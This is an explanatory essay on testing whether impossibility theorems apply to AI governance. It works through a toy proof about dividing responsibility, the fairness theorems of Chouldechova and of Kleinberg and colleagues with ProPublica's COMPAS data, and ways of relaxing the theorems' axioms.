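# How to judge whether an impossibility theorem applies to real AI governance

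## What an impossibility theorem says and what it leaves open

An impossibility theorem is a mathematical proof that a stated set of requirements cannot all hold together under stated conditions. The most famous one comes from economics, where Kenneth Arrow studied procedures for combining individuals' rankings of options into one collective ranking. He proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no such procedure meets a short list of conditions that seem modest, one being that no single person always gets their way. Similarly, in computer science, the CAP theorem shows that no distributed database can always stay consistent, always answer, and also tolerate breaks in the network.

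Researchers have since applied this form of argument to artificial intelligence, and it is now used in debates about AI governance. People cite such proofs to argue that a risk score cannot treat two groups fairly, that nobody can answer for what autonomous AI agents do, or that no system can be aligned with the values of many different people. If a claim like that is right, no engineer can build a system that meets all the requirements at once, and a law should not demand one. But the proof relies on formal definitions, and whether they match the courts, hospitals and companies that a regulator deals with is a separate and mostly non-mathematical question.

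### A theorem small enough to check by hand

Suppose three people jointly run an automated service, the service harms someone, and a rule has to divide the responsibility among them. Here is a complete impossibility theorem about that rule:

1. Each person's responsibility is a percentage, and the percentages add up.
2. Exactly three people can bear responsibility.
3. The shares total 100%.
4. Nobody's share exceeds 30%.
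5. By lines 2 and 4, the total is at most 3 × 30% = 90%.
6. This contradicts line 3, so no rule satisfies lines 1 to 4 together.

Line 1 defines "responsibility" for the rest of the argument. Line 2 is a scope condition, a fact about the world that must be true for the theorem to apply. Lines 3 and 4 are the axioms, the requirements that the theorem places on the rule. Line 5 is the proof, and the conclusion follows it.

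The word "axiom" can mislead here. Logicians use it for something obviously true, but in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, it means something obviously desirable (Endriss and Schmidtlein, *What's in an axiom?*, 2025). Arrow, whose work shaped the field, called his own conditions "value judgments" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). So a person can reject an axiom without making a mathematical mistake.

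The six-line proof is valid. It shows that lines 1 to 4 cannot all hold, but not which to give up. The rule-maker could raise the cap to 33⅓%. Or a fourth person could join the list, perhaps the manager who bought the service, since four people at 30% each can cover 120%. Or the rule could leave a tenth of the responsibility with nobody and let an insurance fund pay for it. Line 1 is also open to challenge, because responsibility need not divide into shares. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold several defendants collectively liable for one indivisible harm. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) cites this doctrine as a precedent for distributed accountability.

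People impressed by a proof tend to overlook ways out of that last kind. Dardashti (2021), *No-Go Theorems*, describes an example from physics. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, under five listed conditions, that the symmetries of space and time combine only trivially with the "internal" symmetries that relate different types of particle. The result ended most of the work on the question. Within a few years, three separate groups, working for other reasons and not citing the theorem, combined the two kinds of symmetry anyway. The proof had no error, but Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted, beyond their five conditions, that the symmetries are represented mathematically by a Lie algebra. The three groups used a more general algebraic structure without quite realising it.

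Dardashti concludes that such theorems are excellent tools for developing a theory but, at first, unreliable tools for stopping a research programme. A thesis on AI systems, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), goes further and treats every impossibility result, properly read, as a design specification that shows which axiom to relax. That seems a little too optimistic. It is always logically possible to reject some step of the argument, but each rejection means giving something up, and people may find none of the options acceptable. Dardashti allows for this: if people explore the alternatives and find each one unacceptable, the case for reading the theorem as a true impossibility gets stronger.

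### From the proof to an institution

Suppose a critic argues that because three clinicians supervise a hospital's diagnostic software, the theorem above shows that the hospital cannot assign responsibility for the software's errors. The critic is tacitly assuming that only the three clinicians, and not the hospital or the software vendor, can bear responsibility. The critic is also assuming that some law or policy caps each person's share at 30%, and that "responsibility" in the hospital's procedures means a quantity that people divide rather than a duty that several of them can owe in full.

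Claims like these, called application premises, assert that a real system or institution matches the theorem's terms. They aren't part of the proof, so checking the algebra can't support them. The evidence for them lies in contracts, statutes, case law and what people in the hospital actually do. Sam Sanders made the same point about physics in a mailing-list exchange, *Provable security and foundations of mathematics* (2019), writing that a no-go theorem applies only if the world satisfies its conditions, and that careful inspection sometimes finds that it does not. Sanders added that conditions can hold when the theorem is proved and lapse later. This happens often in governance, where a hospital can appoint a fourth supervisor at short notice.

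An impossibility proof considers every move of a certain kind and shows that none succeeds. The computer scientist Richard Lipton therefore argued in *are impossibility proofs possible* (2009) that the key issue is whether the list of permitted moves is complete. For the hospital, the critic's list contains only ways of dividing 100% among three people. It omits buying insurance and suing the vendor.

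If an application premise fails, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the hospital. This doesn't prove that what the theorem rules out is possible there, or that the hospital assigns responsibility well, or at all. The hospital may still have a serious problem for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

### Why weak axioms make a strong theorem

Some impossibility theorems are much harder to escape than others, largely because their axioms demand less. The more an axiom rules out, the stronger it is. A theorem that needs only weak axioms is therefore stronger than one that reaches the same conclusion from strong axioms.

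The toy case makes this easy to see. Any rule that keeps everyone under 20% also keeps everyone under 30%. So a proof that no rule can respect a 30% cap settles the matter for a 20% cap as well, while a proof for the 20% cap leaves the 30% cap untouched. More generally, with *n* people, a cap of *c* on each and a required total of *t*, the requirements conflict exactly when

*n* × *c* < *t*.

With three people and a required total of 100%, every cap below 33⅓% is impossible. With a 30% cap, every required total above 90% is impossible. Stating the theorem this way shows where the conflict begins, which is much more useful to a rule-maker than knowing only that 30% fails. Thomson (2023), in *Characterizations and Impossibilities*, considers the real aim of axiomatic work to be uncovering such trade-offs between axioms, or between parameterized versions of them.

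In voting theory, the Anonymity axiom requires a voting rule to treat all voters the same. Nondictatorship requires only that no single voter decide every result. Any rule for two or more voters that satisfies Anonymity also satisfies Nondictatorship. A theorem that uses Nondictatorship therefore applies both to people who want all voters treated the same and to people who only object to dictators, and neither group can dismiss it by saying that this axiom demands too much.

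Endriss and Schmidtlein propose a way to quantify this. They define the strength of an axiom as the proportion of all conceivable rules that violate it. In the toy case, with shares in steps of ten percentage points, there are 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 ways to give three people a share each before any axiom applies. The 30% cap leaves 64 of these and the 100% total leaves 66, so each axiom alone excludes about 95% of the possibilities. Endriss and Schmidtlein also suggest measuring how surprising a result is by dividing the combined strength of the axioms by the sum of their separate strengths. The two axioms here together exclude everything, so the result is 1 / (0.95 + 0.95), or about 0.53. For any such pair the figure must lie between 0.5 and 1, so the toy theorem is close to the least surprising impossibility that two axioms can produce. We learn more when several mild requirements turn out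 to be incompatible than when two very demanding ones do.

A proof that weakens one assumption may add others, though. Coleman and Mandula were improving on earlier theorems. William McGlinn's of 1964 had assumed a good deal about how the two symmetries fit together, and Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh's of 1965 assumed less but still covered only structures of finite size. Coleman and Mandula removed the restriction to finite size but, as Dardashti notes, added several new physical and mathematical assumptions. It is therefore worth comparing all the assumptions of each theorem, not just the one an author emphasizes having weakened.

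### The vocabulary of prediction

Many of the theorems that matter for AI governance are about systems that make predictions about people. These theorems use a few terms that are easy to confuse. Suppose a bank uses a tool to predict which of 1,000 borrowers will default, and later finds out who did.

| | Borrower defaults | Borrower repays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool predicts default | 80 | 45 | 125 |
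| Tool predicts repayment | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- The **base rate** is the share of people who have the outcome: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of those without the outcome whom the tool wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of those with the outcome whom the tool misses: 20 of 100, or 20%.
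- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of positive predictions that prove correct: 80 of 125, or 64%.

The tool is wrong about 45 of the 125 borrowers it flags, more than a third, even though its false positive rate is 5%. The false positive rate counts those 45 people as a share of everyone who repays, while the predictive value is the share of flagged borrowers the tool is right about. A borrower who repaid and a loan officer reading the tool's output can each reasonably be satisfied or dissatisfied with the same table.

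Many tools give a score instead of a yes or no. The usual requirement for these is calibration, which means that a given score should match the observed frequency of the outcome. If the bank's tool gives 100 borrowers a 30% risk and about 30 of them default, it is calibrated at that score. Calibration within groups is stricter, because the score must match the frequency in each group separately. Suppose 50 of those borrowers live in the city and 50 in the country, and 20 of the city borrowers default but only 10 of the country borrowers. The 30% score is right overall, but the tool is not calibrated within groups, because the true frequencies are 40% in the city and 20% in the country. The fairness theorems of 2016–2017 concern what happens when several of these quantities must match across groups whose base rates differ.

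### Who makes such claims about AI

The fairness theorems are part of a larger literature. Mario Brcic's web page *Impossibility theorems in AI* lists seven families of claims, including that people cannot fully verify an intelligent system, predict its specific actions, get explanations from it that are both completely accurate and comprehensible, or safely control a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. Five of the seven entries cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the proofs start by defining superintelligence as strictly more intelligent than humans, while others use self-reference, like the sentence "this sentence is false". Brcic and Yampolskiy surveyed the field together in 2021 and sorted its theorems by mechanism. They found that some were too specific for wide use or carried implicit assumptions that limit their application. They also found that the deductive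 results rule out a 100% guarantee of security, which is a much narrower limit than the titles of the claims suggest.

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. "Accurate" means that the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. "Trusted" means that some people assume it is accurate. "Human-level" means that it has at least some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. The proof builds a program out of the AI system itself, designed so that the system would contradict itself if it ever answered that the program always halts. An accurate system therefore declines to answer. But anyone who trusts the system can prove in a few lines that the program does halt, and so can solve a problem that the system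 cannot, which means the system is not human-level. Panigrahy and Sharan say that the three properties may still be possible together under looser definitions, including useful ones.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) draws the bolder conclusion that no AI system is a "safety-critical" system in the engineer's sense. One stated assumption is that a system counts as safe only if someone proves that it causes no catastrophe on any possible input. Yao argues that the barriers persist even when a small error rate is acceptable, and adds that the acceptable rate must approach zero as systems grow more capable, because society tolerates less risk when the possible damage is greater. That addition is an application premise. It may well be true, but it would need evidence about how societies treat risk.

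Policy arguments also draw on claims of this sort. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, relies partly on hardness and impossibility results to argue that societies should invest now in resilience and continuous monitoring instead of waiting for a solution to alignment. Großmann concedes that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The recommendation would be sensible even if verification were possible but took a lot of resources, so it depends less on the theorems than the title implies. Tibebu and Shemtaga's policy argument depends more on their accountability theorem, which they acknowledge holds within a specific formal model.

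To judge whether an impossibility theorem applies, a reader can first write it out in full, with its definitions and scope conditions, because summaries nearly always drop some of them. The next step is to weaken the axioms, for instance by treating nearly equal values as equal, and see whether the conflict survives. If it does, the reader can ask whether governance should require each axiom and check the definitions for unstated assumptions. The reader can then check which real cases the theorem covers, decide whether any supporting simulation adds evidence or only repeats the proof, and measure how large the conflict is in real data. The implications for a rule or policy come last because they depend on all the earlier answers.

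## Write out the theorem in full: the fairness results

The slogan that fairness is mathematically impossible grew out of an argument about one piece of software. The easiest way to find the exact claim behind the slogan is to start with what each side counted.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a tool that Northpointe sold to American courts and prisons. It combines criminal records with a defendant's answers to a questionnaire to produce several scores from 1 to 10. One of these estimates the risk that the person will reoffend. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Race is not among the 137 questions.

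The news organisation ProPublica made the accusation of racial bias in *Machine Bias*, an investigation published in May 2016. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the method and the counts. The reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for Broward County, Florida, where judges mainly use them to decide whom to release before trial. They searched public records to see who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They treated any medium or high score as a prediction of "higher risk".

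| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

ProPublica compared error rates and found that COMPAS was too severe more often with Black defendants and too lenient more often with white defendants. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, 805 had a higher score, a false positive rate of 44.9%. For white defendants, the figure was 349 of 1,488, or 23.5%. Among defendants who were rearrested, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low score, which made them false negatives.

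Northpointe replied that this was the wrong comparison. Its own analysis looked at predictive parity. On the counts above, 63% of the higher-risk predictions about Black defendants proved correct, as did 59% of those about white defendants, so a judge could read "higher risk" in much the same way for either group. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) argued similarly in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, though they did not work for Northpointe and said they were not advocating COMPAS. They checked each risk band separately and found that the police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% of those with medium scores, and 73% and 75% of those with high scores. They also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. But ProPublica had tried counting only the high scores, and the gap in false positive rates remained, at 16% for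 Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the dataset behind these figures had inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affects the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates.

Both sides' arithmetic was correct, but they divided the same counts by different totals, as the borrower and the loan officer in the previous section would. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) describes the debate as one about the right way to measure racial bias, not about the data. Nobody had yet explained why a tool that did well on one measure did so badly on the other.

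### Deriving the identity

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova found that one equation connects all the quantities in the dispute. Her derivation, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), needs only the four cells of the table. Suppose one group has *N* people and base rate *p*.

1. By the definition of the base rate, *pN* people have the outcome and (1 − *p*)*N* do not.
2. The tool misses a share FNR of the people with the outcome, so it correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them.
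3. Of all the people it flags, a share PPV are correct and a share 1 − PPV are not. The number of false positives is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV times the number of correct flags, or (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × *pN*.
4. The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome. *N* cancels, which leaves

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

We can check this with the bank from the previous section. Its base rate was 10%, its PPV 64% and its FNR 20%, so its false positive rate should be 1/9 × 9/16 × 0.8 = 0.05, which matches the 5% in the bank's table.

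The equation requires no statistical assumptions or modelling. It holds for any yes-or-no prediction about any group, as long as the tool gets at least one positive prediction right and some people lack the outcome. Any three of the four quantities determine the fourth.

Suppose groups A and B each have 300 people, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3, but the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.4 in group B.

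- **Group A:** 150 people have the outcome, and the tool flags 105 of them. For 60% of its flags to be correct it must also flag 70 people wrongly. That is 70 of the 150 without the outcome, so the FPR is about 0.47.
- **Group B:** 120 people have the outcome, and the tool flags 84. It must flag 56 wrongly, out of 180 without the outcome, so the FPR is about 0.31.

A person in group A who will never reoffend has a 47% chance of being falsely flagged, compared with 31% in group B, though nobody designed the tool to produce this gap. Group A has more correct flags and therefore, at a fixed PPV, more false ones. It also has fewer people who will not reoffend, so the false flags fall on a larger share of them.

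In the numbered form of the toy theorem in the previous section, the result looks like this:

1. A tool sorts the members of two groups into "higher risk" and "low risk".
2. The groups' base rates differ, and both lie strictly between 0 and 1.
3. The PPV is the same in both groups and lies strictly between 0 and 1.
4. The FNR is the same in both groups.
5. The FPR is the same in both groups.

These five lines cannot all be true. Lines 3 and 4 imply that the last two factors of the identity are the same in both groups and that neither is zero. Line 2 implies that the first factor differs. So the false positive rates differ, which contradicts line 5. Lines 1 and 2 are scope conditions, and the equalities in lines 3 to 5 are the axioms.

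### Two details that are easy to lose

The theorem needs the words "strictly between 0 and 1" in line 3. Suppose a tool flags exactly half of the people in each group who will reoffend, and nobody else. Real tools don't behave like this, but its PPV would be 1, its FPR 0 and its FNR 0.5 in every group, whatever the base rates, so an imperfect tool would meet all three equalities. The restriction appears in Chouldechova (2016), the first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, but the revised version omits it when stating the result.

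The revision also corrected a more important error, the 2016 claim that a calibrated score must have the same PPV in both groups once someone applies a cutoff. Chouldechova had stated the result for calibrated scores on that basis, but their PPVs can differ. Suppose a tool is calibrated for both groups and labels everyone with a score of 60% or more as higher risk, and the only scores in that range are 60% and 80%. If three quarters of the flagged people in one group score 80%, the PPV there is 75%. If only a quarter of them do in the other group, the PPV is 65%. The 2017 version therefore makes predictive parity the axiom and notes that calibrated scores can fail it.

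The terminology makes this mistake easy. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives both "predictive parity" and "group-calibration" as other names for sufficiency. The two terms mean nearly the same thing for a yes-or-no label but not for a score with many values, so a reader has to check the definition rather than rely on the name.

### Three conditions on a score

At about the same time, three researchers proved a related theorem about scores, without any cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider any method that gives each person a probability of having the outcome. They ask for three things:

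- **Calibration within groups:** as before, each score matches the frequency of the outcome in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. If people who never reoffend have an average score of 40% in one group and 27% in the other, those in the first group look more dangerous though they have behaved no worse.

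The proof takes only a few lines. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of its members with the outcome, and *x* the average score of those without. Calibration means that at every score level, the scores add up to the number of people there who have the outcome. Adding up all the levels, the average score in the whole group must equal *p*. But that average is also a mixture of *x* and *y*, so

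(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or, rearranged, (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*).

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *y* is less than 1, dividing gives *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side is too, and the base rates are equal. If *y* is 1, then *x* is 0. Everybody with the outcome scores 100% and everybody else scores 0%, so the tool is never wrong.

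Suppose the base rate of reoffending is 0.5 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and people who reoffend have an average risk score of 60% in both groups. Calibration then conflicts with equal average scores for people who don't reoffend, because it forces those averages to be 40% in group A and about 27% in group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the theorem has only two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, though such a score does not distinguish between people. Equal base rates only make it possible to meet the conditions together, and a badly built tool can still violate all three.

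The theorem is broad in other respects. The proof assumes the tool has the true probability for every combination of recorded facts about a person, so more data on the same facts would not remove the conflict. The theorem covers any method of producing the scores, including a panel of human experts, and makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from. Kleinberg and colleagues add an approximate version for scores that nearly meet the conditions.

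COMPAS falls outside both exceptions. In the Broward County data, the base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Prediction is also far from perfect, since Raghavan cites Northpointe's own analysis, which put the tool's AUC at about 0.7. The AUC is the chance that the tool ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Applying the theorem still requires one small premise, because a COMPAS score is a number from 1 to 10 and not a probability. Raghavan converts each score to a probability by taking the share of defendants with that score who have the outcome.

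### Labels, scores and the gap between them

| | Chouldechova | Kleinberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A yes-or-no label | A probability |
| Predictions mean the same in both groups | Equal PPV | Calibration within groups |
| Errors fall equally on both groups | Equal FPR and equal FNR | Equal average scores, with and without the outcome |
| Exceptions | Equal base rates, or no false positives | Equal base rates, or perfect prediction |

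A yes-or-no label is a score with only two values, so the theorem about scores also covers labels. But calibration requires more than equal PPV, because it also applies to the "low risk" label. The tool that flags half of the reoffenders and nobody else has equal PPV in both groups, and the theorem about PPV doesn't rule it out. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, though, a third of the people it labels low risk reoffend in one group and a quarter in the other, so it fails calibration.

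Neither theorem covers a combination of requirements that matters more for policy: calibration for the scores and equal error rates for the labels. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, observe that each theorem places all its requirements on one output, either the score or the label. In practice, many tools involve both, since a judge or lender sees a score and then applies a cutoff.

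That is often possible. Groups A and B again have 300 people each, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. If a tool can sort people with an FPR and an FNR of 30% in both groups, it flags 150 people in group A, of whom 105 reoffend, and 45 of the 150 people it does not flag also reoffend. In group B it flags 138 people, of whom 84 reoffend, and 36 of the 162 people it does not flag also reoffend. Each person's score can then be the reoffending rate among the flagged or unflagged people in their group: 70% and 30% in group A, and about 61% and 22% in group B. These scores are calibrated within groups by construction, and a cutoff of 50% for everyone produces equal error rates, although the base rates differ.

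Nothing here contradicts either proof, because the PPVs are unequal (70% and 61%) and so are the average scores of people who reoffend (58% and 49%). Reich and Vijaykumar give exact conditions for when the combination exists, and it exists more often when the tool has more informative data. Using the Broward County scores, they built a modified version of COMPAS that stayed calibrated and had no racial gap in error rates at the cutoff ProPublica used.

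The method moves some people to a different score at random, which would be hard to explain to a defendant. Raghavan also points out that the human decision maker would have to apply the cutoff and do nothing else, which may not be admissible in practice. These are good reasons to hesitate over the method, but they are not mathematical ones. The theorem that calibration and equal error rates "cannot both hold" does not apply to this method, so it is not a reason to reject it.

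### What neither theorem contains

Neither proof includes a term for the decision that follows a prediction. To connect error rates with harm, Chouldechova had to add a hypothetical sentencing rule under which everyone labelled high risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties then equals the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the maximum is one year longer than the minimum, the 21-point difference in false positive rates in Broward County makes the average penalties differ by about two and a half months. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, and there the same false positives bring a benefit. Scores have also led to harsher sentences. ProPublica describes a Wisconsin judge who saw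 a man's COMPAS scores, threw out a plea deal for one year in county jail, and imposed two years in state prison.

The theorems also leave out how bad each kind of error is. The false positive rate measures unnecessary detentions and the false negative rate measures missed reoffenders, but neither shows how many of one are worth accepting to avoid one of the other. In estimates that Chouldechova cites, a false negative is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. The theorems hold for any of these figures, so somebody has to choose one before deciding which imbalance is worse.

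The theorems also don't explain why the base rates differ. The outcome in the COMPAS data is a new arrest, and many crimes never lead to one. According to FBI figures quoted by Chouldechova, the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 60% of people reoffended in each of two groups, but the police caught five sixths of the reoffenders in one group and two thirds in the other, the measured base rates would be 50% and 40%. The theorems would then apply to predictions of arrest but not to predictions of crime, for which the base rates are equal.

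The proofs also do not settle whether a court should require equal PPV, equal error rates or calibration, which is a moral and legal question. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they do not recommend a way to handle the conflict.

### How the summaries went wrong

Later in 2016, ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* covered the proofs and reported that the way COMPAS was written "guarantees" that it will wrongly identify Black defendants as future criminals more often than white ones. The article mentions differing arrest rates and predictive parity, but the headline omits both conditions and presents a conditional result as a fact about all risk scores. Even with those conditions, the guarantee is too specific. The identity rules out equal PPV, FPR and FNR together, but a designer who keeps the PPVs equal can still choose which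 error rates are unequal. Chouldechova calculated that the false positive rates could be equal with both PPVs at the white defendants' 59%, though this would require a terrible trade-off in which the tool missed around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, up from 28%.

A better option is to let PPVs differ between groups. The same ProPublica article reports that Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward County scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. The share of correct predictions stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. The article calls the bias inevitable, but it also describes how to remove it if we accept predictions that are more reliable for one group than for the other.

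The theorem accounts for only part of the disparity, although "inevitable" also suggests that it accounts for all of it. In ProPublica's counts, the odds of rearrest, *p*/(1 − *p*), were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. If the two groups had equal PPVs and equal FNRs, the identity would therefore give a false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. It was higher because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested but only 52% of the white ones, and the small difference in PPV offset only part of that effect.

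Shorter versions of the theorem leave out even more of its conditions. ProPublica quoted the claim in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) that it is "actually impossible" for a risk score to satisfy both fairness criteria. Read alone, the line leaves out base rates and exceptions, and doesn't show whether the criteria apply to scores or to labels.

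One error in the coverage came from confusing two fractions and is unrelated to the theorem. ProPublica wrote that white defendants with low scores were far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with low scores. Its own counts show the reverse. The police rearrested 461 of 1,600 low-scoring white defendants (29%) and 532 of 1,522 low-scoring Black defendants (35%). The writers apparently described the false negative rates, which are shares of the people who were rearrested, as shares of the people with low scores.

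The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017) repeated that mistake and presented the proofs as new research to support a racial bias challenge to COMPAS. The evidence for such a challenge is the measured gap in false positive rates, 45% against 23%. Adding the theorem could help Northpointe's lawyers instead, because it implies that any replacement for COMPAS with equal PPVs, including a judge's unaided yes-or-no predictions, would also have unequal error rates as long as the rearrest rates differ.

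## Weaken the axioms and see what remains

The proofs in the previous section assume exact equality, but few regulators would insist that two rates match exactly, so it helps to check whether weaker axioms still conflict. An analyst can first drop each axiom in turn while keeping the others, then restore it in a milder form, such as treating rates within five percentage points of each other as equal. The contradiction may disappear immediately, shrink gradually or persist. A theorem is fragile if small changes like these remove the contradiction and robust if they don't. The same theorem can be fragile in one respect and robust in another.

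### Drop one axiom at a time

Chouldechova's theorem has three axioms: equal PPV, equal FNR and equal FPR. Take groups A and B again, with 300 people each and base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. Dropping any one axiom removes the contradiction, at a different price each time:

- Without equal FPR, the tool from the previous section is allowed, with its false positive rates of 47% and 31%.
- Without equal FNR, a tool can have a PPV of 60% and an FPR of 31% in both groups, but it misses 53% of the reoffenders in group A and 30% in group B.
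- Without equal PPV, the error rates can match, but "higher risk" is a more reliable label in group A than in group B.

So the theorem needs all three axioms. If the contradiction had remained without one of them, that axiom would have been redundant, and the theorem would be stronger than it looked.

Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, ran this test systematically on six common fairness measures. They looked for maximal sets, which are combinations of measures that can hold together but can't do so with any other measure from the list added. They found twelve, seven with two measures and five with three. A rule that requires four of the six is therefore too demanding, but one that requires two or three may be feasible, depending on which ones.

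Even after an axiom is weakened, a practical problem can remain. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) replaced the requirement that two error rates each be equal across groups with a milder one, that a weighted sum of the two rates be equal across groups. This creates new possibilities, but they found that enforcing calibration as well was still problematic, and their experiments on several datasets supported this finding.

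### Relax an axiom by degrees

If the error rates are kept equal instead, the PPVs have to differ, by an amount that depends on those error rates. A tool with an FNR and an FPR of 10% flags 135 reoffenders and 15 other people in group A, for a PPV of 90%. In group B it flags 108 reoffenders and 18 others, for a PPV of 85.7%, about 4 points lower. For a tool with an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 40%, the gap is about 10 points.

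| FNR in both groups | FPR in both groups | PPV, group A | PPV, group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 95.0% | 92.7% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 10% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 4.3 |
| 20% | 20% | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |
| 30% | 40% | 63.6% | 53.8% | 9.8 |

With a tolerance of five points, the 10% tool passes and the last tool in the table fails, though the base rates are the same. Under the exact theorem, the two tools are equivalent because both violate equal PPV.

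The pattern is easier to see in the ratio of correct flags to false ones. For the 10% tool the ratio is 9 in group A and 6 in group B, and for the last tool it is 1.75 and 1.17. As long as the two groups have equal error rates, group A's ratio is 1.5 times group B's however good the tool is, because the odds of reoffending are 1.5 times as high in group A. But as both PPVs approach 100%, the same factor makes a smaller difference in percentage points. For these base rates the gap between the PPVs never exceeds about 10.1 points, so the last tool is close to the worst case. A tool with equal FNR and FPR passes the five-point test if both are about 12% or less.

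A regulator can also spread the tolerance over all three axioms. Suppose a tool has an FNR of 35% and an FPR of 40% in group A, and 30% and 35% in group B. Its PPVs are 61.9% and 57.1%, so no gap between the groups exceeds five points, though the tool makes mistakes about as often as the last one in the table. But among people it labels low risk, 37% reoffend in group A and 24% in group B. Chouldechova's axioms don't cover that figure, so a rule that relaxed only those axioms would miss the difference.

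Whether real tools pass such tests is a matter of measurement, which a later section takes up.

### The approximate theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for scores that only nearly meet the three conditions. Suppose calibration within groups and both balance conditions hold with a relative error of at most *ε*. Then at least one of two things is true: the base rates differ by no more than *f*(*ε*), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − *f*(*ε*) in both groups. The function is

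*f*(*ε*) = √*ε* × max(1, 3√*ε* + ¾),

which shrinks to zero as *ε* does. In other words, a score that nearly meets all three conditions needs nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

This is consistent with the table, where a tool with 10% error rates passes a five-point test although the base rates are ten points apart, because the theorem defines "nearly" loosely. For *ε* = 0.05, *f*(*ε*) is about 0.32, so base rates of 0.5 and 0.4 count as nearly equal. For these two groups, the theorem rules nothing out until *ε* falls below about 0.009. At that point it requires people who reoffend to have an average score of about 90% or more.

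The two tests also measure tolerance differently. Kleinberg and colleagues use relative errors, so a 5% tolerance on a risk of 10% is half a percentage point. Among people whom the 10% tool labels low risk, 10% reoffend in group A and 6.9% in group B. The rates differ by about three points, but group A's is nearly one and a half times group B's. A regulation would have to specify "within 5%" or "within five points", because these are very different rules.

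The function *f* is just what their proof happens to deliver. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive an exact equation that gives a much sharper answer. For a score, let FNR be 100% minus the average score of people with the outcome, and FPR the average score of people without it. Let *u* be a group's base rate minus its average score, which is how far the tool underestimates the group. Let *d*₁ be the difference between the two groups' average scores among people with the outcome, and *d*₀ the same difference among people without it. Then

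(*p*_A − *p*_B) × (FNR_A + FPR_A) = (*u*_A − *u*_B) + *p*_B*d*₁ + (1 − *p*_B)*d*₀.

Calibration makes both *u* terms zero, and the balance conditions make both *d* terms zero. If the base rates differ, FNR and FPR must then add up to zero, which is the exact theorem again. But the equation also covers every case in between. Suppose a regulator accepts a difference of up to *t* in *u*, in *d*₁ and in *d*₀. The right side is then at most 2*t*. With base rates ten points apart, FNR and FPR together can be at most 20*t*:

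- With a tolerance of one point, they can add up to no more than 20%, so only a very accurate tool passes.
- With a tolerance of five points, they can add up to 100%. A tool that gives everyone in group A a score of 47.5% and everyone in group B 42.5% passes, though it cannot tell any two members of a group apart.

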